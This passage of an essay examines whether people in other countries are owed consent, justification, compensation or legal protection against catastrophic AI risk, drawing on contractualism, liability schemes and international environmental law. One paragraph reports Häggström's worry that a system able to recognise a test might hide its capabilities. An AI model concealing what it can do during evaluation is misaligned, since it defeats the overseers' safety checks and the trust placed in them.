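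One is the essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with dangerous technology. Rost's bibliography gives it a subtitle saying that superintelligence without humanity's consent is theft, but the subtitle on the essay itself is about closing "the Gates to AGI and Superintelligence" and building other things instead. In a footnote to the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre objects that the discussion has sidelined nearly all of humanity, and urges the people left out to demand to be included. In the last chapter, *The choice before us*, he allows that humanity could go further, given strong safety guarantees and "after a meaningful global dialogue". That would be a collective decision, and some people would presumably be on the losing side.

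Rost's other source is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. If its title is right, consent is irrelevant because no vote could authorise the project.

The public campaign is vaguer. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". An institute press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, criticizes companies for proceeding without "broad public consent" and quotes Aguirre as saying that the institute had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, but none of the developers had. The institute had polled only Americans, not people abroad such as the schoolteacher in Uruguay. Of those polled, 64% thought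 nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

The statement's wording allows different readings, as two signatories quoted in the release show. Russell describes it as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures", which people who hold the protection view could endorse as it stands. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, wants the public to have "a much stronger say", which is closer to the inclusion view.

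Häggström gives up on individual consent and asks instead for "democratically legitimate collective consent", through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. But people who are outvoted haven't consented. If "humanity's consent" means a collective decision, then asking for it is the same as holding the inclusion view and needs the same defence. National elections would not even produce such a decision, since the schoolteacher in Uruguay would still have no vote that counted.

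### A justification for each person

People who can't get everyone's agreement might still be able to give everyone a good reason for what they do. This is the central idea of contractualism, the moral theory that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed. An action is right if it can be justified to every person, meaning that it is permitted by some principle that no individual could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on her own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh a large one. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) gives an example in which we can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare other people a mild headache. Contractualists would save Ann, however many people would otherwise get headaches.

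The theory suits the protection view. It requires those who endanger the schoolteacher to justify the risk to her in particular, not just show that the world gains on balance, but it gives her no power over the decision. But it is hard to say how strong her complaint is when nobody knows whether the harm will happen.

Rüger explains the two main answers with a case devised by the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of these vaccines:

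- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each of them with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, with each child's chance independent of the others'.
- Vaccine 3 saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom we can identify by their genes.

On the *ex post* approach, we compare the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. Under Vaccine 2 about 1,000 children will die, and a child's death is a far stronger complaint than a paralysed leg, so we must choose Vaccine 1. On the *ex ante* approach, we compare the complaints people have before the decision, weighted by the probability of the harm. Each child's complaint against Vaccine 2 is 0.1% as strong as a complaint against certain death. That is weaker than the complaint against a certain paralysed leg, so we should choose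 Vaccine 2.

Frick's case for the ex ante approach begins with a single child. Suppose that life in full health is worth 10 to her, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 gives her an expected value of 0.999 × 10, or 9.99. Anyone who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. Afterwards we could tell even the parents of a child who died that we had done what was best for that child on the evidence we had. Scanlon originally favoured ex post reasoning but changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

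Rüger finds the argument seductive but rejects it with a thought experiment. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. We must choose whether he shoots at the one weak box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, whose flying glass will disfigure the occupants and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires us to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which. Shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected well-being of 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62, while shooting at the others gives each about 9.52. So on the ex ante approach we should let somebody die, merely because we don't know who it is. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

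The ex post approach has the opposite fault. As Zameska describes it, this approach gives an outcome full weight however improbable it is. Taken strictly, that would forbid Sunday drives, since someone might die and the driver would lose only an outing by staying home.

A third proposal, in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, is to discount complaints by the objective risk, not by how likely the harm seems to us. This may matter a good deal for AI, because once the company has settled on its design, the system may already be bound to turn out either lethal or harmless, and the stated probability may reflect only the engineers' ignorance. If the system is lethal, everyone on Earth resembles Zeta in the weak box. But the company could not use this test beforehand, because it doesn't know which kind of system it is building.

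### Two ways to risk eight million lives

Two hypothetical cases show what these tests leave out. In case A, a company switches on a system that has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people. In case B, the company releases a chemical that gives each person an independent 0.1% chance of dying.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 8 million | 8 million |
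| Chance that nobody dies | 99.9% | Practically zero |
| Actual deaths | None, or all 8 billion | Almost certainly between 7.99 and 8.01 million |
| Survivors who could seek compensation if people die | None | About 7,992 million |

If people have a right only against harm, case B clearly violates it, because about eight million people are practically certain to die. That right gives much weaker grounds for condemning case A, because the company will probably violate nobody's right, and if it does, no one will survive to object.

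McCarthy's right against risk covers both cases from the start, which is an improvement. But if the burden on each person is the badness of her own death multiplied by 0.1%, that burden is the same in A and B, and so is the amount of good needed to justify imposing the risk. Counting expected deaths also gives a tie.

The ex ante test doesn't distinguish the cases either, and it permits a surprising amount of risk in both. Suppose the company's product would also lower everyone's risk of dying from disease by one percentage point. The test would permit it because it is in each person's interest. Häggström reports similar reasoning from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI because AI might save humanity from other dangers. But the test might permit the product even if hardly anyone benefited. Suppose it would save just one identified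 patient from certain death. Her complaint against forgoing it is a thousand times as strong as any other person's complaint against the risk, and contractualists do not add complaints together. Taken on its own, the ex ante test would let the company kill about eight million people in case B to save her.

The ex post test avoids that result. It forbids case B, unless the alternative is about as bad for somebody, because people will certainly die and they will have the strongest possible complaint. Whether it forbids case A depends on how we read it. If it counts only the complaints that somebody is practically certain to have, it lets the company go ahead, since there will probably be no complaints. If it counts every possible complaint at full strength, it forbids case A, along with the Sunday drive. Most people would want a small chance of killing everyone to need a much better justification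 than a small chance of killing Jones, and neither reading gives that result.

Some considerations favor case A. It gives a 99.9% chance that everyone lives, whereas case B almost guarantees one of the worst disasters in history, so a person who wanted to avoid any deaths would choose case A. And because everyone in case A shares the same fate, nobody dies so that others can benefit.

But case A could also end human history. Häggström cites philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that about 10 million billion people might live on Earth in the future. If their lives count, a 0.1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of 10,000 billion lives, which makes case A incomparably worse. Häggström now regards this argument as an impractical detour, since the people already alive are reason enough to worry.

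The schoolteacher could prefer case B without thinking about the distant future. If she died in case B, her pupils would almost certainly survive, whereas in case A they would die with her, along with her family and everyone who might have remembered her. Her chance of dying is the same in both cases, but they are equally bad for her only if her own survival is all she cares about. McCarthy's test and the ex ante test could take this into account by counting the loss of what she cares about as part of the harm to her.

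Case A is also much harder to learn from. After case B, the world would see eight million dead and would presumably stop the company from releasing anything else. If companies took the risk in case A a hundred times, there would be about a 90% chance that nothing happened and a 10% chance that everyone died. Each release without a disaster would make the next one look safer. Häggström makes the same point about Aaronson's limit. If every new model carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after a few dozen releases. So a limit that seems tolerable for one training run may be intolerable as a general rule, and a justification to the schoolteacher has to cover all the risks that companies and governments allow, not just the latest one.

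### Paying for risk

In case B, the company could at least pay the families. Goodin, who argued for a nearly universal vote, also offered the alternative of compensating people who are affected by a decision but excluded from the demos. Compensation fits the protection view rather well. If a fishing village loses its catch to a foreign dam, a large enough payment might leave the villagers about as well off as before, even though they have no vote on the dam.

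McCarthy's theory explains why the company would owe the money. As with the neighbour and the drug, someone can owe compensation even for permissibly infringing a right. But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante test cannot explain why the victims of risky but useful practices should receive reasonable compensation. If the risk really was in a victim's interest when others imposed it, the family seems to have no complaint under the test.

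Compensation also need not wait for an injury. Most theories of liability require that one person harmed another, and usually that the first was at fault. In *Liability and Risk* (1996), McCarthy criticised these requirements and developed a theory based on the risk that one person imposed on the other. A government might then charge the company for the risk. If it valued each life at $1 million, which is low, a 0.1% risk of death would cost $1,000 a person, or $8 trillion for the world's 8 billion people. That is roughly a quarter of annual US GDP. The calculation is crude, but it suggests how much of the cost a company avoids when it imposes such a risk without paying.

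Charging an AI company for the risk it imposes would not settle whether it may impose it. Nozick asked why a state should not let people do whatever they like to one another so long as they compensate their victims. Part of his answer was that if people could assault others for a price, everyone would live in fear, and those who were never assaulted would get nothing for having been afraid. Nozick also thought that a state should compensate people whom it bars from ordinary activities because they would endanger others, such as an epileptic who may not drive. An AI company would have little claim to such compensation, since training a superintelligence is not an ordinary activity.

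Some industries already have schemes for harms too large for one firm to cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* compares those for nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and environmental damage to find arrangements that AI policy could borrow. These include strict liability, which makes a firm pay whether or not it was careless. Another is "channelling", which directs all claims to a single party so that victims don't have to work out which of many suppliers was to blame. Others would pool the risk among firms or pay victims from a common fund.

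Nuclear power combines several of these. Private insurers cover accidents up to a ceiling, and the state often backs them for larger ones. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act requires each operator to buy insurance, and requires the operators of the country's other large reactors to contribute if an accident exhausts it. In 2024 the two layers came to roughly $16 billion, which is about the most the industry would have to pay. Congress would have to decide what to do about losses above that.

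Such a scheme could pay for many serious accidents, but $16 billion shared among the families of the eight million dead in case B would come to $2,000 per death. Copying the scheme would also require insurers to estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. They can use past claims to do this for familiar dangers, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes both the probability and the severity of AI risks as indeterminate, so insurers would not have an exact figure like the 0.1% in the example.

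The comparison with vaccines has a different weakness. Governments compensate people injured by vaccines partly because everyone benefits when others are vaccinated. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* asks whether public money should support a private technology that does not clearly provide such a benefit. If taxpayers covered losses above a cap, the company would keep the gains from a successful training run, while the public would pay for most of the damage from a disaster. A fund set up by Congress also might not pay claims from people harmed in other countries, such as Uruguay.

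The schemes for financial crises and environmental damage are less encouraging. In a financial crisis, governments have an incentive to act alone and improvise. Environmental damage can be so gradual and widespread that private insurance cannot cover it, and political and economic resistance often delays international remedies. An AI disaster could combine these difficulties, since it might be sudden and worldwide.

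### What compensation cannot do

The threat of having to pay is supposed to make companies careful, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the developer is worth $1 trillion. At $1 million a life, the damage in case B comes to $8 trillion, so the families would get at most an eighth of what it owed them. Once the possible damage exceeds the company's value, a worse disaster would cost its shareholders nothing extra.

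In case A the gap is far larger. Eight billion lives at $1 million each come to $8,000 trillion, so a 0.1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $8 trillion. The shareholders can lose only their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $1 billion, and a successful training run might easily be worth more than that to them. If the run killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a claim or hear it. The shareholders would die too, which ought to make them careful, but that reason would be just as strong if they had no liability.

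Requiring more insurance would help with smaller disasters. A system that can disable a hospital may share faults with one that could do much worse, and an insurer facing the hospital's claim would have reason to insist on repairs. This is a good reason to hold AI companies liable for lesser harms. But for the largest harms, insurers face the same limits as the companies, since they can pay only what they have and would not survive human extinction.

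If a risk could kill everyone, or so many people that no fund could compensate the survivors, most of what the protection view promises has to come before the event. Redress can't help the schoolteacher if she and everyone else who might receive it are dead. An explanation or a hearing helps her only if someone can still change the plan. Her remaining claim is to prevention. Those who control the risk must reduce it to a level they can justify to her, and must stop the training run if they can't.

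This claim does not require them to remove every risk. Häggström points out that crossing a street has some tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, yet nobody thinks we should all stay at home. Reasonable people differ on how small a chance has to be to be acceptable. But prevention can't wait for proof that the danger is real, since the only conclusive proof might be the disaster itself. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies this reasoning to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves beyond human control. Such a process might slow down and stop by itself, but it would be imprudent to rule the danger out.

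Häggström would require developers to show that a system's risk is small before they release it, but he doubts that their current tests can show this. No finite set of tests covers everything a system might meet in use, and a system that can recognise a test might hide what it can do. If he is right, a company could run every test it knew and still have nothing adequate to tell the schoolteacher. It would then owe it to her to delay the release. If it went ahead anyway, she would need a government to stop it in time, and hers has no authority to do that.

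## What does international law give people exposed to danger from another country?

A government with no authority over a foreign company may still have a legal complaint against the company's home state. Under the no-harm rule, a country may not let people use its territory in ways that do serious damage in another. This is part of customary international law, the rules that bind all states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. The no-harm rule grew out of disputes about smelter fumes and sea mines, and arbitrators, judges and a UN commission have since worked out in some detail what it requires.

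International law comes close to the protection view. A country that endangers people abroad should weigh their interests, tell them about the danger, hear their objections and see that victims get compensation. It need not give them a vote or their government a veto. But states owe most of these duties to other states, and a person in danger can rarely bring a case herself.

### From smelter fumes to the climate

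In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. A private company owned the smelter, but the tribunal held Canada responsible for controlling it. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, traces the duty to prevent environmental harm abroad to this ruling.

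*Trail Smelter* covered only serious injuries that the victim state could prove by "clear and convincing evidence", so it is little use to people who fear an accident that hasn't happened yet. The *Corfu Channel* case offered them more. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it ruled that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. The sailors therefore had a claim to information about the danger before it harmed them.

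The International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts and clarifies international law for the UN, began work on harm from lawful but dangerous activities in 1978. It finished 19 articles on prevention in 2001 and a set of principles on compensation in 2006. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the final stage of the work, recounts it in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The UN General Assembly took note of both texts, but states have never turned the articles into a treaty, so the articles bind governments only where they restate customary law. Pemmaraju thinks courts have since confirmed their main parts as customary law.

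The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad. In its commentary on them, the International Law Commission (2001) explains that "significant" harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious, and that the risk depends on both the probability of harm and its severity. The articles therefore apply to a factory that will very probably poison a few fields across the border and to one that has a small chance of wiping out a town, but not to one that has a very small chance of causing moderate damage. The risk is judged as a well-informed observer would see it, even if the factory's managers sincerely believe the factory is safe.

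The harm must also come from the activity's physical consequences, which excludes the effects of a central bank's interest rates. The articles cover an arms dump because it might explode, but they don't cover the risk that a government might decide to fire the weapons. It is unclear whether they would cover dangerous software. Pemmaraju reports a proposal by the legal scholar Akiko Takano to extend similar duties to cyberattacks, which may cause only financial damage.

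In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that the no-harm rule also requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate system, even though all of them contribute to it. Until then, it was unclear whether the rule applied to dangers that many countries create together. Pemmaraju thought in 2023 that climate change had to be treated on a different basis, and some governments told the Court that the rule covered only direct harm from one country to another. Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one sets out what the Court thinks existing law requires.

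### How careful does a state have to be?

Under the no-harm rule, a state owes *due diligence*, which means doing everything it reasonably can to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm abroad. If a government licenses a chemical plant carefully, inspects it regularly and enforces the rules, it has not broken this duty even if the plant explodes and kills people in another country.

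A government that never inspected the plant has broken its duty, and according to the International Court of Justice a state can be responsible for such a failure even if no damage follows. In this respect the law resembles a right against risk more than a right against harm, although damage matters when somebody claims reparation.

Governments can't choose their own standard of care. During the American Civil War, a British yard built the *Alabama*, a Confederate warship that captured or destroyed dozens of Union merchant ships. Britain later argued before arbitrators that it had owed only the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators replied that Britain had overlooked a neutral state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. By the same reasoning, a state today could not excuse itself by pointing out that its laws gave it no power over a dangerous company.

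States sometimes admit their failures. After a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry properly.

How much a state must do depends on the circumstances. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* (2025), identifies seven elements in the Court's climate opinion:

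- appropriate laws, backed by enforcement
- scientific and technical information
- international rules and standards
- the state's own capabilities
- precaution
- environmental impact assessment
- notification and consultation

Some of these are steps a state must take, while others make the standard stricter or looser. A rich country with a well-staffed regulator must do more than a poor one. New knowledge can also raise the standard, and a state must look for the knowledge it needs to judge a risk. Above all, the more probable and serious the harm, the more a state must do.

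The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", partly because the science is beyond dispute. The standard is less clear for a catastrophe that is improbable or whose probability experts dispute. The severity of the harm should raise the standard, while the lack of firm evidence might lower it. The Court held that a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of danger, and that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay prevention. The International Law Commission expects much greater care with "ultra-hazardous" activities, which rarely go wrong but cause grave damage when they do. But neither body sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

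Foreigners will usually find it hard to prove that a regulator was careless, because they have not seen its files. This may be why the Commission's commentary places more of the burden of proof on the state that allowed the activity. Foster wonders whether the Court is moving in the same direction. Under the Court's opinion, a country that stays outside the climate treaties and does not cooperate with their members bears the full burden of showing that its policies comply with customary law. Foster also notes that leaving the Paris Agreement does not release the United States from the customary duty.

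### What the state of origin must do

Suppose a government wants to let a company build a large chemical works on a river, a few miles upstream of another country. In the language of the 2001 articles, it is the *state of origin*. It has to do the following:

1. **Authorise.** The company may not start without the government's permission. The same goes for existing works and for any major change to them. If the company breaks the conditions, the government must act, and if necessary withdraw permission.
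2. **Assess.** Before deciding, the government must have an assessment of the harm that the works could do across the border to people, property and the environment. The company will normally write it, but the government must get an authority to evaluate it and take responsibility for the conclusions.
3. **Notify.** If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government must send it to the neighbouring state along with the technical information behind it. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before making its decision.
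4. **Consult.** If either state asks for talks, both must try in good faith to agree on measures to prevent the harm, or at least to minimise the risk.
5. **Balance interests.** In those talks the two states must weigh the danger against the value of the works to the state of origin. They also consider what prevention would cost, who might help pay for it, whether the company could build elsewhere or use a safer process, and how strictly the neighbour regulates its own chemical works.
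6. **Keep watch.** Once the works is running, the states must go on exchanging information. The state of origin must also prepare for emergencies and tell its neighbour about one immediately.

A neighbouring state that learns of the works only from the newspapers can ask for notification if it documents its reasons for concern. If the state of origin still sees no significant risk, it must explain why and, on request, hold talks. During the talks, if the neighbour asks, it must take feasible steps to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the works for a reasonable period.

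The articles also require both states to inform the people likely to be affected, on either side of the border, and find out what they think. The Commission explains that the aim is to let people who might be harmed put their case to the officials who will decide, which gives them a hearing but not a vote.

The state of origin can withhold information that is vital to its national security or that would reveal industrial secrets, though it must still provide as much as it can. The Commission describes this exception as narrow, but it could be broad for technologies that governments treat as strategic and companies treat as trade secrets.

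### No veto

The neighbour can't stop the project by refusing to agree. If the talks fail, the state of origin may go ahead, though it must still take the neighbour's interests into account. The International Law Commission reasoned that these activities are lawful and usually matter to the economy of the state of origin. If that state had to wait for agreement, its neighbour could block them by dragging out the talks.

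A tribunal had taken a similar view in 1957, when Spain objected to a French plan to divert water from Lake Lanoux, in the Pyrenees, for hydroelectric power. It held that France had to consult Spain in good faith but did not need Spain's consent.

The Uruguayan schoolteacher's country has been on the other side of such a dispute. Uruguay authorised pulp mills on the river that forms its border with Argentina without first informing the commission that the two countries had set up to manage the river. Argentina sued. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform and negotiate. As Pemmaraju explains, the Court also held that this duty gave Argentina no veto. Argentina had not shown that Uruguay had broken its substantive duty to prevent pollution, so the Court awarded it only a declaration that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties, and the mill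 that had opened stayed open.

The articles therefore require something like Stilz's substantive justification, a fair balance between the interests of everyone affected, but they don't give the affected state a share in the decision. If the two states can't agree, the state of origin decides the balance itself, even though it has an obvious interest in the result. Its neighbour can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, whose report both states must consider in good faith, but it can't insist on taking the dispute to a judge. Pemmaraju recalls that many members of the International Law Commission opposed any compulsory system for settling disputes.

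The state of origin also makes the first judgement about whether there is a significant risk, and most of the later steps depend on that judgement. In 2015, the International Court of Justice decided two linked cases between Nicaragua and Costa Rica about the San Juan River. It held that Nicaragua did not have to carry out an impact assessment or consult Costa Rica for its dredging of the river, because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm across the border. It also held that Costa Rica should have assessed the effects of a road it built along the river, even though Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm.

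If a state regulates carefully and an accident happens anyway, the duty of due diligence gives the victims nothing. The Commission's 2006 principles are meant to fill this gap. They recommend that states make the operator pay victims promptly and adequately, whether or not it was at fault, and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If that money runs out, the state of origin should ensure that more is available. Its courts should also offer foreign victims remedies at least as good as those for its own people. But these are recommendations, mostly worded with "should", whereas the Commission's articles on prevention use "shall". Equal treatment may also do little for foreign victims if the country's own citizens get poor remedies.

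### Sulphur over Texas

The procedure suits a factory near a border, but it fits less well when one country could endanger or help everyone on Earth. In Neal Stephenson's story, for example, the Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere, a form of solar geoengineering. The particles would reflect some sunlight but might shift rainfall.

The articles would apply on a natural reading, because the billionaire's sulphur would have physical consequences, he would launch it from American territory, and even a small chance of disrupting the monsoon would count as a low probability of disastrous harm. The United States would therefore have to decide whether to permit the launches, assess their effects abroad, notify every state that might be harmed, and wait up to six months for replies. It would then have to consult any state that asked. Low-lying countries might urge it to allow the launches,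 while countries that depend on the monsoon might urge it to stop them. None of them would have a veto, so American officials would have to make the final decision, weighing the risk of floods in some countries against the risk of drought in others.

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion gives people at risk from another country's geoengineering only a little guidance. The court did not mention geoengineering by name, but it acknowledged that a measure meant to limit climate change might itself create a risk of significant harm abroad. It held that states should use readily available technologies that can address a risk, and use "prudence and caution" where a technology poses further risks. That seems to rule out reckless deployment, but a government could accept this standard and still argue for or against careful deployment.

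Compensation would be even harder to obtain, because a state whose harvest failed would have to show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful conduct and its loss. The Court thought this test flexible enough for climate change, where scientists can often show that warming has made heatwaves or floods worse. But harvests also failed before anyone launched sulphur, so the United States could reply that this one would have failed anyway.

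A state that has suffered no damage might still be able to complain. The Court held that the duty to protect the climate system from greenhouse gases is owed to all states. Any state may therefore demand that a wrongdoer stop, but only an injured state may claim reparation for itself. The ruling concerned greenhouse gases, but the Court's reason, that all states share an interest in the atmosphere, seems to apply to sulphur too.

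Governments have already faced a very small version of the problem. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying a little sulphur dioxide from Baja California, in Mexico. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments, which it could do because the launches took place on its territory. If the company had launched from Texas, Mexico could have asked for information, an assessment and talks, but the United States would have made the decision.

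### The public abroad: Hinkley Point C

The 2001 articles contain little about how a state should listen to people across the border. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty mainly among European countries, is more specific. If a project such as an oil refinery or a nuclear power station is likely to have a significant harmful effect in another member state, the country planning it must notify that state and produce an assessment. The assessment must describe reasonable alternatives, where appropriate, including not building at all. It must also identify gaps in knowledge and include a summary that non-specialists can understand.

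People in the affected area abroad must have an opportunity to take part in the assessment equivalent to that of the country's own public. The government must then take due account of their comments and send the affected state its final decision and the reasons for it. Foreigners therefore have the same right to object as people who live beside the site, but only the local residents can vote against the government that approves the project.

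The dispute over Hinkley Point C, a nuclear power station in the west of England, showed how much depends on the word "likely". The British government concluded that the station was not likely to have significant effects abroad, did not notify other countries under the treaty, and approved the station in 2013. An Taisce, an Irish heritage charity, challenged the decision in the English courts. The site is about 150 miles from the Irish coast, and a severe accident in unfavourable weather could plausibly have affected Ireland. The charity lost the case and a 2014 appeal. The judges accepted that "likely" meant a real risk, and that the government could treat an accident on that scale as too remote to count.

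Sylvia Kotting-Uhl, a Green member of the German parliament, and an Irish environmental group took the matter to the committee that monitors compliance with the treaty. In 2016 the committee concluded that Britain should have notified its neighbours, because nobody could rule out significant harm abroad if a major accident happened. The committee looked mainly at how bad such an accident would be, whereas the English judges had looked mainly at how unlikely it was. The committee's approach is closer to the Commission's definition of risk, which expressly includes a low probability of disaster.

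Kotting-Uhl also complained under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on the public's environmental rights. In 2017 its compliance committee found that Britain had not given the German public a proper chance to learn about the project and take part. Neither committee could cancel the consent. The British government belatedly invited other countries to comment, and construction continued.

### Can one person enforce any of this?

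The Espoo and Aarhus committees were unusual in listening to a member of the public. Most of the law described so far gives rights to states, so a person can't press her complaint herself if her government doesn't want to.

Under the 2001 articles, the state where the danger originates must not exclude people from its courts because of their nationality, where they live or where the injury might occur. But people abroad get no more access than the state's own people have, so if its own people can't sue a chemical plant until it explodes, people abroad can't either.

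Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden went further in a 1974 convention. Someone in one of these countries who may suffer from an environmentally harmful activity in another can ask the courts or authorities of that other country to decide whether the activity is permissible. She can also ask for preventive measures and appeal, on the same terms as a local company or other legal body. This is close to the power to contest that the strongest form of the protection view would give her, but few people elsewhere have a similar power.

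Human rights law looks more promising, since individuals can often bring complaints themselves. But most human rights treaties protect people only within a state's "jurisdiction", which usually means its territory. The European and Inter-American human rights courts have ruled differently on when jurisdiction extends further, and the International Court of Justice did not decide the question in its climate opinion.

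In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young Portuguese people complained to the European Court of Human Rights about greenhouse gas emissions from their own country and 32 others. They said heatwaves and forest fires kept them indoors and made them afraid for the future. The Court had previously recognised a state's jurisdiction abroad mainly where the state controlled a foreign area or its agents had power over a person, as when soldiers detain someone. The applicants argued that the other 32 countries controlled their interests by controlling the emissions that threatened them.

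The Court accepted that states control the emissions from their territory and that these emissions affect people abroad. It still refused to extend jurisdiction on that basis, because states would then owe human rights duties to people almost anywhere in the world. Portugal did have jurisdiction over the applicants, but they had not first gone to the Portuguese courts. The Court therefore declared the whole case inadmissible without deciding how likely or serious the harm was.

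On the same day, the Court upheld a complaint by an association of older Swiss women that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. In Strasbourg, people can sometimes hold their own government to account for a worldwide danger, but not a foreign government merely for contributing to it.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a different view in its 2017 advisory opinion OC-23/17. Colombia had asked for the opinion because it was worried about the effect of large building projects on the Caribbean, and there was no claimant. The Court advised that a person abroad comes within a state's jurisdiction if an activity on that state's territory is causally linked to the violation of her rights and the state has effective control over the activity. Under this test, the state need not control her or the place where she lives.

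The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child used a similar test in 2021 when 16 children, including Greta Thunberg, complained about the emissions of five countries. The committee agreed that the countries had jurisdiction over the children, but rejected the complaint because the children had not first tried the national courts.

The Inter-American test suits the schoolteacher much better than the European one. Uruguay, Argentina and Brazil are all parties to the American Convention on Human Rights, so she might be able to use the test against a dangerous project in Argentina or Brazil. The United States signed the convention in 1977 but never ratified it.

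She could avoid the problem of a state's jurisdiction by suing the company itself in its home country, as the Peruvian farmer and mountain guide Saúl Luciano Lliuya did. His house is in Huaraz, below a glacial lake that has grown as the ice has melted. In 1941 the lake flooded the city, destroying part of it and killing well over a thousand people. In 2015 Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE, which by his account had produced nearly half a per cent of all industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked it to pay the same share, about €17,000, of the cost of protecting his house from a flood.

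Lliuya relied on a provision of the German Civil Code that protects owners from interference with their property. The higher regional court in Hamm ruled on his appeal in May 2025 and accepted much of his argument. It held that a large emitter can in principle be liable for the effects of climate change, even on a house on the other side of the world. It also held that if the danger is real enough, the emitter may have to contribute to preventive measures before any damage occurs. People exposed to a catastrophe would need this sort of claim.

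Lliuya still lost because the court held that the flood risk was too low to be a concrete danger to his property. The court's expert put the chance of floodwater reaching the house in the next 30 years at about 1%, or roughly one in 3,000 a year, and thought the water would be too shallow and slow to threaten the building. The court did not allow a further appeal.

A court might well act on a lower probability when a claim concerns danger to life than when it concerns a few centimetres of water in a house. But Lliuya's case shows a difficulty for anyone who sues over a shared danger. He could ask the court to protect only his own house, so the judges did not have to consider what a flood might do to the rest of the city. If 100,000 people each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in the same disaster, any one of them suing alone might look fairly safe. A government complaining on behalf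 of them all could describe the danger as a small chance of losing a city, which the Commission's definition of risk clearly covers.

Many people must therefore rely on their own government to take up the complaint. That government may have good reasons not to, such as trade or an alliance with the country responsible. Even a willing government may have no court available, because the International Court of Justice can decide disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in the 1980s, so Uruguay could sue it there only with American consent or under a treaty that already gave the court jurisdiction.

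## Are people in other countries protected against catastrophic AI risk today?

People's protection depends on what companies and governments actually do, as well as on what the law would let people claim. If the United States supervised its AI companies strictly, and the companies warned people abroad of dangers and compensated them for any damage, the schoolteacher in Uruguay might be safe even if she had no one she could sue.

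At present the schoolteacher gets very little of the protection she is owed under the protection view, but that doesn't refute the view. An employer who fails to pay his workers still owes them their wages, and his failure doesn't show that he owed them seats on the board instead. Similarly, if nobody protects the schoolteacher from dangerous AI, somebody may be failing in a duty to her, but it doesn't follow that she should have had a vote. A supporter of the inclusion view needs a further argument, either that nobody will reliably protect people who have no share in power, or that excluding her would be wrong even if she were safe.

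### What experts expect by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers, some of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

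The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this twice, first assuming that nobody would add new safeguards and then assuming that companies and governments would adopt practical, cost-effective ones. These are some of the average probabilities they gave for a catastrophe:

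| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
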